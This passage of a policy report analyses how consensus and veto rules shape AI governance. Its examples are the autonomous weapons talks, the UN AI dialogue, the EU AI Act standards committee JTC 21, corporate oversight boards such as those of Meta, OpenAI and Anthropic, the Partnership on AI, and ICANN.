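Before these talks, the convention had produced new weapons law under the same consensus rule. In 1995 its parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. In 2003 they adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, contrary to a *Guardian* report that the convention had produced no new weapons law in 30 years. Armed forces had less at stake in blinding lasers, which few of them wanted, whereas several of the convention's parties already use AI on the battlefield.

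### Leaving for another forum

States that can't get past a veto can negotiate somewhere else, and they have done so several times.

| Treaty | Why its supporters went elsewhere | How they could adopt it | Large military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | The convention's 1996 mines protocol stopped short of a ban | By two-thirds if consensus failed | The United States, Russia and China stayed out |
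| Cluster munitions, 2008 | The 2006 review conference did not agree to negotiate a ban | By two-thirds if consensus failed | The United States, Russia and China stayed out |
| Arms trade, 2013 | Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a UN conference | By General Assembly vote, 154 to 3 | China joined in 2020; the United States signed but never ratified; Russia stayed out |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Nuclear-armed states would not negotiate a ban | By conference vote, 122 to 1 | No nuclear-armed state joined |

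Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition and nuclear treaties, told the *Guardian* that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The cluster munition talks took that long, from a first meeting in Oslo in February 2007 to the treaty's adoption in Dublin in May 2008.

Landmines allow the closest comparison, because governments wrote two sets of rules for the same weapon within about 18 months. The 1996 protocol, adopted by consensus, bans undetectable anti-personnel mines and requires those scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted it. The 1997 treaty, negotiated at a conference that could vote, bans anti-personnel mines altogether. During the final talks the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, which it could have insisted on under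 consensus. The other governments refused, and the United States didn't sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out of the treaty.

Whether a strict treaty that some states reject protects more people than milder rules they accept depends partly on how the treaty affects states outside it. Open trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended after 1997, and the United States largely stopped using them for decades. In 2016 the American manufacturer Textron stopped making cluster bombs, citing falling orders and the political climate, although its government had never joined the ban. Milder rules don't guarantee good conduct either, as Russia's heavy use of mines in Ukraine shows.

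Those effects weaken when members feel threatened by a state that has not joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty, citing the danger from Russia, and Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty the same year. The United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

Autonomous weapons are likely to be harder to deal with this way than mines. Most armies could give up anti-personnel mines without losing much, but many now see autonomy as the way to keep drones working when an enemy jams the radio link to the pilot. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a software setting may be all that separates a drone that needs its operator's approval to strike from one that doesn't. States are therefore less likely to trust that others are complying, and less likely to accept limits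 that their rivals have not accepted.

A majority vote in November would probably have started treaty negotiations, but Russia and the United States would have been unlikely to join the treaty. Without them, it could still bind many of the countries that make or buy these weapons, and perhaps China, if its reported willingness lasted. It could also set a standard for everyone else. These benefits make a strong case against the consensus rule, but the case is weak if the aim is to constrain the two governments that objected most.

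The General Assembly offers a way to start such negotiations because it decides by vote. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily in the committee that handles disarmament, by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything* notes that the United States supported the first two and voted against the third, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The 2025 majority is much larger than the group of states that wanted a treaty mandate a year later, partly because the resolution asked for less. It called on the convention's parties to complete their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", which left the work in the forum where Russia has a veto.

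Some campaigners think the new mandate will delay an exit. Before the conference ended, Løvold told Reuters that the draft looked designed to keep the talks "trapped in the dysfunctional consensus process for years to come". Governments that might have started a separate process in 2027 can now say they are waiting for the experts to finish in 2028. But a credible threat to leave could improve what the experts produce. Russia's veto matters less if the other governments are ready to write the treaty without Russia, just as Hungary's veto mattered less when EU governments prepared to fund Ukraine on their own.

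### UN bodies that do not negotiate

The UN's newer AI bodies avoid the veto mostly by not negotiating. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", in which governments, companies, scientists and civil society meet for two days a year to compare practices and review the panel's reports. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in May 2027. The two ambassadors who chair it write a summary, so there is no agreed text for a government to block.

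The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. The United States objected to the first group in February 2026, but the Assembly appointed it by 117 votes to 2. If the appointments had needed consensus, the United States could have kept the seats empty, as it has at the WTO's Appellate Body.

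Governments also don't have to approve the AI panel's findings. They do approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, line by line and by consensus, which gives reluctant states a chance to soften the wording. The AI panel is free of that pressure, but its reports don't commit any government to accepting them. Influence over both AI bodies therefore lies mainly with the experts who write the reports and the chairs who decide which views the summary includes.

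Governments may return to negotiation later. The resolution that created the Dialogue provides for them to seek "common understandings" after the 2027 session. Camelli and de Mooij want to go further, with a roadmap whose annexes governments would negotiate and carry out. These would include a declaration on AI and information and a shared framework for testing the most capable models. Governments would then have to choose how to adopt the roadmap, and a state that voted against the panel's members would have good reason to ask for consensus.

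## European AI standards committees

The committee that writes European standards for AI also works by consensus, but it has deadlines because a law depends on its work. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow human oversight. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.

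Since 1985, EU lawmakers have set essential requirements for products, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked standards bodies to fill in the detail, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to an official inquiry. If the Commission approves the resulting standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, an authority that thinks the company has broken the law has to prove it.

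Companies are allowed to show compliance without following the standards, but in practice they may have no alternative, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, adds that the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that such standards "form part of EU law".

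Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, explain that lawmakers delegate to standards committees because engineers have expertise they lack and a standard is easier to update than a law. But the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and a committee that writes a standard on bias has to consider how much bias is acceptable, a question engineering alone can't settle.

### How a draft becomes a standard

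CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. More than 1,000 experts take part in its five working groups, joining through their national standards bodies. Hennessy and Mügge describe JTC 21 as the two organisations' largest technical committee.

A working group drafts a standard and seeks consensus, which in standards bodies allows dissent but not sustained opposition from an important interest. The draft then goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and send comments, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The working group deals with the comments, the national bodies hold a Formal Vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish it.

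The national votes are weighted. Under the two organisations' internal regulations, a draft passes if at least 55 per cent of the bodies voting are in favour and their countries have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the voting countries. Abstentions don't count. If the bodies of all 27 EU countries voted and no others did, 15 would have to be in favour, so 13 could block a draft. The German, French and Italian bodies could also block it together, though not alone, because nearly half of the EU's people live in those three countries.

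| Stage | Who decides | What stops a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | Experts, by consensus | Sustained opposition from an important interest |
| Public enquiry and Formal Vote | National standards bodies, by weighted vote | More than 45 per cent of votes cast, or countries with more than 35 per cent of the voters' population |
| Citation in the Official Journal | European Commission | The Commission's refusal |

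The votes are therefore harder to obstruct than the stages before and after them. Commission officials attend the committee as non-voting observers, but the experts have good reason to listen to them because a standard that the Commission won't cite gives companies no presumption of conformity. Two committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened when drafts departed from the Act, though the researchers could not verify this independently.

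Companies cannot vote on the standards that the EU requests. In 2022 the EU restricted those decisions to national standards bodies, after the Commission complained that some multinationals had gained more votes than the bodies representing all stakeholders. The complaint was mainly about ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. Company employees can still draft the standards and sit on the national committees that advise on how a country should vote.

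### Missed deadlines

On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards covering ten areas by April 2025. That month the two organisations said the work would run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). In June the Commission nevertheless reset the formal deadline to August 2025, and the committee missed that deadline too.

On 30 September that year, the Technical Board, which oversees the work of both organisations, put off new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October it adopted measures intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The Board asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the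 texts "for information and final comments". If the vote at the public enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the Formal Vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard.

The leaders of several of the projects protested within days. They wrote that handing the drafts to "handpicked" experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The committee's chair responded with a plan to carry out the decision while taking their concerns into account, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce.

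In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until standards and other support were ready. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records that ministers adopted the amending law on 29 June 2026. The law postpones the duties to fixed dates, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

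In the same month CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, the first standard written for the AI Act, which covers how AI providers should manage quality. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the two organisations expected the Commission to cite it later in the year. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standard came out that month and that the others were still in development.

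The table compares the plans the committee announced in late 2025 with what had happened by then. A draft that was still in development may already have reached public enquiry.

| Draft standard | Plan in late 2025 | Position by 21 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Close the enquiry on 22 January 2026 | Approved in June, published in October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Finish the draft by mid-December 2025 | Sent to enquiry in May |
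| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Open the enquiry on 23 January 2026 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Open the enquiry on 11 February 2026 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | Open the enquiry by February 2026 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | Rewrite the draft before Christmas 2025 | In development |
| Datasets, and bias | Circulate working drafts by early 2026 | In development |

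The logging draft, *prEN 18229-1*, was originally due to go to enquiry on 12 February 2025, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue, so it was more than 15 months late. Three weeks into the Technical Board's target quarter, one of the requested standards was ready.

### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC gave the need for consensus as a reason for the delay when they announced it in April 2025. The clearest evidence of this comes from the risk-management draft. In November 2025 its working group was finishing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests" from participants. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, also reports difficulty reaching agreement on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects of the drafts that the Technical Board fast-tracked.

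Consensus was not always the obstacle. The quality-management group agreed unanimously on its draft on 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Board's meeting opened. Publication took another year, so the enquiry, comments, approval and editing added at least as much time as missing the first deadline had. The Board's measures also failed to keep the other drafts on schedule. The logging draft, part of the trustworthiness work, reached enquiry four months after the date the committee had announced once the new drafting arrangements were in place. It might have taken longer without those arrangements.

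This evidence isn't enough to estimate how much delay the consensus rule caused, because JTC 21 has no control group like the one Simcoe used for internet standards.

The novelty and volume of the work probably explain a good deal. The Commission made its request more than a year before the AI Act's final text appeared, so the experts began writing standards for a law that was still changing. They couldn't just adopt international standards either. The Commission found the main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable because it treats risk differently from the Act. In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 projects in November 2025, of which 31 were intended as harmonised standards, meaning standards that support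 EU law. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, warns that figures as high as 40 overstate how many standards the Act needs, but calls the scale of the committee unprecedented.

The Commission also gave JTC 21 a very short original deadline of less than two years. European standards take six years to write on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to reduce this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). EN 18286 took about three years from request to approval, which was late by the Commission's timetable but faster than average.

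At the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission said the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The committee has more than 1,000 experts, but about 200 people registered for that meeting, and fewer still are likely to write text. ETUC asked for more contributions to the datasets draft in its December 2025 newsletter. The Technical Board's freeze on unrelated projects makes sense only if the same people were working on too many things. Consensus makes such a shortage worse because someone qualified has to answer each of the 400 requests.

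The Commission isn't a neutral source, since it set the deadlines and its own reviews added work. In February 2025 about a dozen officials commented on all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. That autumn the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft and asked for so many improvements that the drafting team started a comprehensive rewrite. These reviews may save time by catching faults before a standard is finished, but they also show that the Commission can delay a draft that the experts are content with.

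Some companies benefit from the delay. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the postponement. But the banks did not necessarily cause it, and the committee had missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed to move the dates.

Companies' incentives to finish the standards have changed with the Act's deadlines. Under the original Act, the duties would have applied in August 2026 whether or not the standards existed. Companies had a reason to want the standards finished, because without them each company would have had to work out alone how to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have made the duties wait for the standards, up to a final date, so anyone who slowed a draft could also have delayed the duties. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead,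 which removes most of the reward for delay. Companies may still reason that the EU has postponed the duties once because standards were missing and could do so again.

Records of who raised which objection, and how the text changed in response, would help to distinguish between these explanations, but CEN and CENELEC keep them confidential.

### Who writes the drafts

The makeup of the committee is in dispute. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 per cent of 143 committee members came from companies or consultancies. Academics made up 16 per cent (23 people) and civil society 9 per cent (13), according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an article about the findings. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policy on AI to a private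 body was "deeply problematic".

According to a survey the Commission cites, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee. The committee's own task group on inclusiveness began the survey in March 2025.

Both figures could be right. The survey covers only people who chose to answer it, and the 143 members in the campaigners' report are a small part of the 1,000 or more experts now involved. The categories also differ, since a self-employed consultant might count as "independent" in the survey and as a consultancy in the report. Neither figure measures how much anyone wrote, and four people whose employer pays them to draft full-time will probably shape a text more than ten who read it in the evenings.

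Outsiders can't check experts' other affiliations, because the committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. Even the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no access to this information. The code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that isn't in the official minutes.

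Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

The Commission replied that the court's ruling on public access to standards does not cover minutes and drafts, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It added that releasing these documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected applying to the standards committees the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and much of the expertise with them. That is a fair objection to banning experts with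 conflicts of interest, but not to publishing their names.

CEN and CENELEC pointed out in an annex to the Commission's reply that their procedures are public and that anyone can comment at the enquiry stage. They said they had publicised this committee more than usual, through a website and the inclusiveness newsletter. However, under their regulations, working documents should stay within the participating bodies.

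In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote that the Commission had clarified its oversight but that transparency remained an open issue. Her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more, and she suggested ways for it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The decision neither confirms nor refutes the campaigners' charge of dominance, because she examined the Commission's conduct and not whether any company had shaped a standard in its own favour.

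Evidence that large firms dominate the committees shows that they have an opportunity for capture, and some evidence points against dominance. Small Business Standards, which the EU funds to represent small firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards, and the trade union confederation €366,000. These organisations can argue and comment but have no vote, and small firms may share large firms' dislike of strict rules.

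Civil society has less access to international standards committees than to European ones. ETUC and Small Business Standards can join European committees by right, but some international committees have turned them away. About 20 of the international AI standards published or under way overlap with JTC 21's programme and may contribute to harmonised standards.

### What a small drafting group changes

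The Technical Board's October 2025 decision made it harder for a minority to block a draft. Previously, experts who maintained a serious objection could stop a working group from sending its text to enquiry. For the six fast-tracked drafts, those experts can now make final comments on a text that others have written.

The same change gives more influence to the people who write the draft. Suppose a working group has 100 active experts, and 20 of them work for companies with the same interest. If the committee chose six of the 100 at random to finish a draft, the chance that at least half of the six came from those companies would be about one in eleven. The Board instead asked for experts who were already active, which is sensible when time is short but favours organisations that can afford to keep people active.

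Normally, a national body can vote yes at the enquiry and expect the working group to address its comments before the Formal Vote. With the Formal Vote skipped, those comments wait for the next version, by which time companies will have built their compliance systems around the first. A national body that cares about a change now has to vote no or accept the text as it stands. Members of an organisation with a unanimity rule face a similar choice, but a single no vote at the enquiry doesn't stop the draft.

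The project leaders who protested had an interest of their own, since they were losing control of the drafts, but their complaint may still be justified. For these six texts, the enquiry vote is the main remaining protection against a badly drafted clause, and national bodies have 12 weeks to judge a document that specialists argued over for years.

The Commission's review is another check. In Copenhagen, the Commission promised to assess every requested standard before the enquiry. Its officials can catch a draft that contradicts the Act, but they have less to judge a draft against where the Act is vague. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the expert who chooses the metric and test conditions largely determines what that means. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content so long as the standard satisfies the law.

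Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write the rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission's October 2026 reform proposal would clarify when it may do so. This fallback would leave members with less to gain from blocking a standard, because the Commission could issue rules even if the committee stalled. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to use the power for the AI Act and was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

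The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It relies instead on a code of practice. Companies can use the code to show compliance, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

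## AI oversight boards and multi-stakeholder bodies

Companies that build general-purpose models answer partly to boards, trusts and expert panels that they set up themselves, and some also join multi-stakeholder bodies with campaigners and academics. Most of these bodies decide by majority or make no binding decisions. Where one does require unanimity, a company could block its decisions by winning over a single member.

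The table compares four of these bodies with ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN does not govern AI, but the people who rewrote its bylaws in 2016 were trying to prevent capture.

| Body | Voting rule | Who appoints members | Who can amend the rules | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Majority of a five-member panel | The board picks candidates; trustees chosen by Meta appoint them | Charter: the trustees, the board and Meta must all agree | The majority decides, and the decision includes the dissenters' views |
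| OpenAI's non-profit board | Majority of directors | The sitting directors | The directors, within undertakings to two state attorneys general | The majority decides |
| Anthropic's company board | Majority of directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of them | The trust's 2023 terms: trustees and stockholders together, or a supermajority of stockholders alone | In October 2026 the chief executive broke ties |
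| Partnership on AI | No vote binds a partner | First board: half from companies, half from outside | The board, but no change can bind a partner | A partner can ignore the guidance or leave |
| ICANN's board | Majority, with higher thresholds for some decisions | A nominating committee and ICANN's member groups | Two-thirds or three-quarters of the board, subject to the member groups | The majority decides |

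### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) assigns each case to a panel, which decides by majority vote if it can't reach consensus. The Board's current bylaws (2025) don't let panel members abstain, so three votes out of five always settle a case.

Majority voting on panels makes Meta's Oversight Board hard to capture one member at a time. Suppose Meta had captured four members of a 20-member board and staff drew each five-member panel purely at random. Captured members would hold a majority on about 3 per cent of panels. If panels had to be unanimous to overturn Meta, a single captured panellist could preserve Meta's decision, and about 72 per cent of panels would include at least one.

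Meta also has influence over who sits on the Oversight Board. It selects the trustees, who manage the company that employs the board's members. Candidates need the support of a majority of the board, but the managers can then reject them. The managers can also dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct. This requires the trustees' consent, which is little protection because the trustees and the managers are the same people. The managers may not dismiss anyone over a content decision.

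Meta also pays for the board, through a trust. It must fund the trust at least six years ahead and can't take the money back, so it can't punish one unwelcome ruling by cutting the budget. But it decides on later funding after reading the trust's annual reports, so members who want the board to survive have reason to care what Meta thinks of it.

The Oversight Board's only unanimity rule covers charter amendments, which need the approval of a majority of the trustees, a majority of the board and Meta itself. Each of the three has a veto, so the board can block cuts to its powers and Meta can block additions. The bylaws are easier to change. Meta can rewrite the articles on its own duties and on who may appeal after consulting the other parties and with the managers' consent, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of the board to remove an authority the board already has.

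Meta can get round much of the Oversight Board's authority by changing its content policies, because the board's panels judge posts against those policies. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and ended its American fact-checking programme. Three months later the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but the board could not reverse them.

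The Oversight Board's recommendations don't bind Meta. In 2023 a panel ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents, and Meta took it down. The panel also urged Meta to suspend his accounts for six months, but Meta refused.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board had much more formal power than Meta's panels, since it controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, whom the four also removed as chair.

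Under a unanimity rule, Altman could have blocked his own dismissal from OpenAI. Excluding his vote, as the League of Nations did with the parties to some disputes, would still have left Brockman with a veto. The majority rule let the board act within a day, but the decision was reversed in less than a week.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Many also had money at stake, because a planned share sale would have let them sell stock at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

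The board could decide who ran OpenAI, but it couldn't force employees to stay or investors to support it. As in Maggi and Morelli's model, a majority decision is fragile if the losing side can leave, and OpenAI's staff could have taken much of the company's value with them to Microsoft.

Whether this was capture is a matter of judgement. If the non-profit board was meant to check commercial pressure, it failed. But employees had reason to object to a board that had barely explained why it dismissed Altman, and a law firm's review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and that his conduct had not required it.

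OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation appoints and can remove all the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI accepted conditions, including this committee's powers.

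The Foundation has strong formal control over the company. At the start, however, almost the same people sat on both boards, so directors had to oversee decisions they had taken part in. The Foundation also received about 26 per cent of the company's shares, which ties its charitable budget to the share price. The new structure does not prevent staff from threatening to leave.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

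Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have backgrounds in areas such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the *Form S-1* the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

The trustees elect their own successors, so neither management nor investors can directly choose the trust's members. Its current members come more from public life than from AI safety. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty.

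The trust's powers beyond choosing directors are less clear. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) credits it with the power to stop company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing rules out any authority over strategy or daily management. Both accounts can be true if the trust acts through its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Anthropic must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives the directors time to object.

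A vacancy can therefore matter more than any vote. When loops described the board on 7 October, the trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors, but one of its four had resigned in May and nobody had replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive breaking ties, so the trust had no majority until it filled the seat. The trustees could do so at any time, whereas members of the World Trade Organization need American consent to fill seats on the Appellate Body.

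Once the company goes public, the seven co-founders will also control a single share, held through a company of their own, that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. They decide by majority how to vote it. If they can't agree, Lichtenberg explains, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of public stockholders. A founder who holds out for a concession therefore risks handing the decision to outside investors rather than preserving the status quo. The share lapses if the founders' company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

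The weakest point of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may be the power to rewrite it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's own lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original terms. Trustees could agree to changes with the stockholders or, until the trust had the power to elect most of the directors, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers called "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow over time.

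Such a failsafe protects investors if the trustees go badly wrong, but it also lets investors remove an obstacle. Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, held no voting shares and so didn't count towards the supermajority, according to a report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

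If that reading is right, employees will have a formal role in the kind of reversal that OpenAI's staff forced informally. An outside buyer would struggle to capture thousands of employees and a majority of the founders. The trust is more vulnerable to the people it is meant to check, if they ever agree that it is an obstacle.

### Advisory councils and the freedom to leave

A company can often close an advisory body it dislikes. On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to consider the ethics of its AI work. Thousands of employees signed a letter objecting to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before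 it had met.

No member had blocked anything, and no voting rule could have saved the council, because Google had not promised it a fixed term or a budget. Some employees would call the outcome accountability, because they had stopped an appointment they thought would harm colleagues. But Google chose to end the whole council when it could have replaced one member.

In 2022, the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced plans to develop such drones for schools. It had not consulted the board about the announcement. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The company had ignored the majority's vote, but the resignations had more effect because they were public and embarrassing.

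Resignation works less well when a body has few obligations for its members. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with academics and civil society. Its first board had equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors. Partners are free to disregard the guidance it publishes, and a 2019 report on risk-assessment tools in criminal justice said its contents should not be attributed to any particular member.

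Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that it had seen no sign of the Partnership changing the companies' attitudes or leading them to consult civil society systematically, and that the role for groups like itself was shrinking. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to endorse because its members included makers of such systems.

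One resignation is weak evidence about an organisation with around a hundred partners, most of which stayed, but it shows the options open to a minority that has no veto in a body whose majority can't bind anyone. Access Now could stay and lend the companies its reputation, or leave and lose what influence it had. The companies faced no comparable choice, because they could stay and adopt only the parts of the guidance they liked. Such a body loses credibility if a campaign group leaves, but if its large companies leave, it loses money and the members whose conduct it hopes to change. This gives the companies bargaining power even when they hold only half the seats on the board.

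### How ICANN guards against capture

ICANN instead faced the threat of capture by governments. Until 2016 it managed the internet's naming system under a contract with the US government. When the US government agreed to give up the contract, it said it would not accept a replacement led by governments. The new bylaws had to let governments advise on public policy without letting a bloc of them take over.

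Governments advise ICANN through a committee. If the committee's advice has full consensus, which the bylaws define as general agreement "in the absence of any formal objection", ICANN's board needs at least 60 per cent of its votes to reject it. The board has 16 voting members, so rejection takes ten votes, one more than a simple majority. Governments have only a non-voting liaison on the board.

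If even one government formally objects to advice from ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, the board must still consider the advice but can reject it by an ordinary majority. The drafters defined consensus in the bylaws because they worried that the committee might switch to majority voting and then claim the protection given to consensus advice for majority positions. A single government can block consensus, but the committee only advises, so deadlock there leaves ICANN free to act.

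The rule lets one government protect a company. In 2013 Brazil and Peru objected to Amazon's application to run the domain .amazon, because the name also belongs to a region. The United States alone reportedly blocked consensus at the committee's April meeting. In July the United States stood aside and the committee advised against the application, which the board rejected the next year. Amazon appealed, and in 2017 an independent panel ruled that the board should have examined the merits itself instead of relying on the governments' consensus. The board let the application go ahead in 2019.

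ICANN's other safeguard is a body of five groups, which represent address registries, national domains, generic domains, ordinary users and governments. They can dismiss the whole board or reject its budget if four of the five agree. Most of their other powers require at least three groups in favour and no more than one against. A single captured group therefore can't force a decision through or block one, though any two groups can block. When the other groups challenge the board for following governments' consensus advice, the governments' group doesn't take part in the decision.

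None of the AI bodies has comparable protection. ICANN could adopt it without driving members away because registries and domain companies depend on a single shared naming system and would lose a great deal by leaving. An AI developer can leave the Partnership on AI and lose almost nothing.

### Redacting outside evaluators' reports

Companies also hold narrower vetoes over what outsiders may publish about them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

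The following month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

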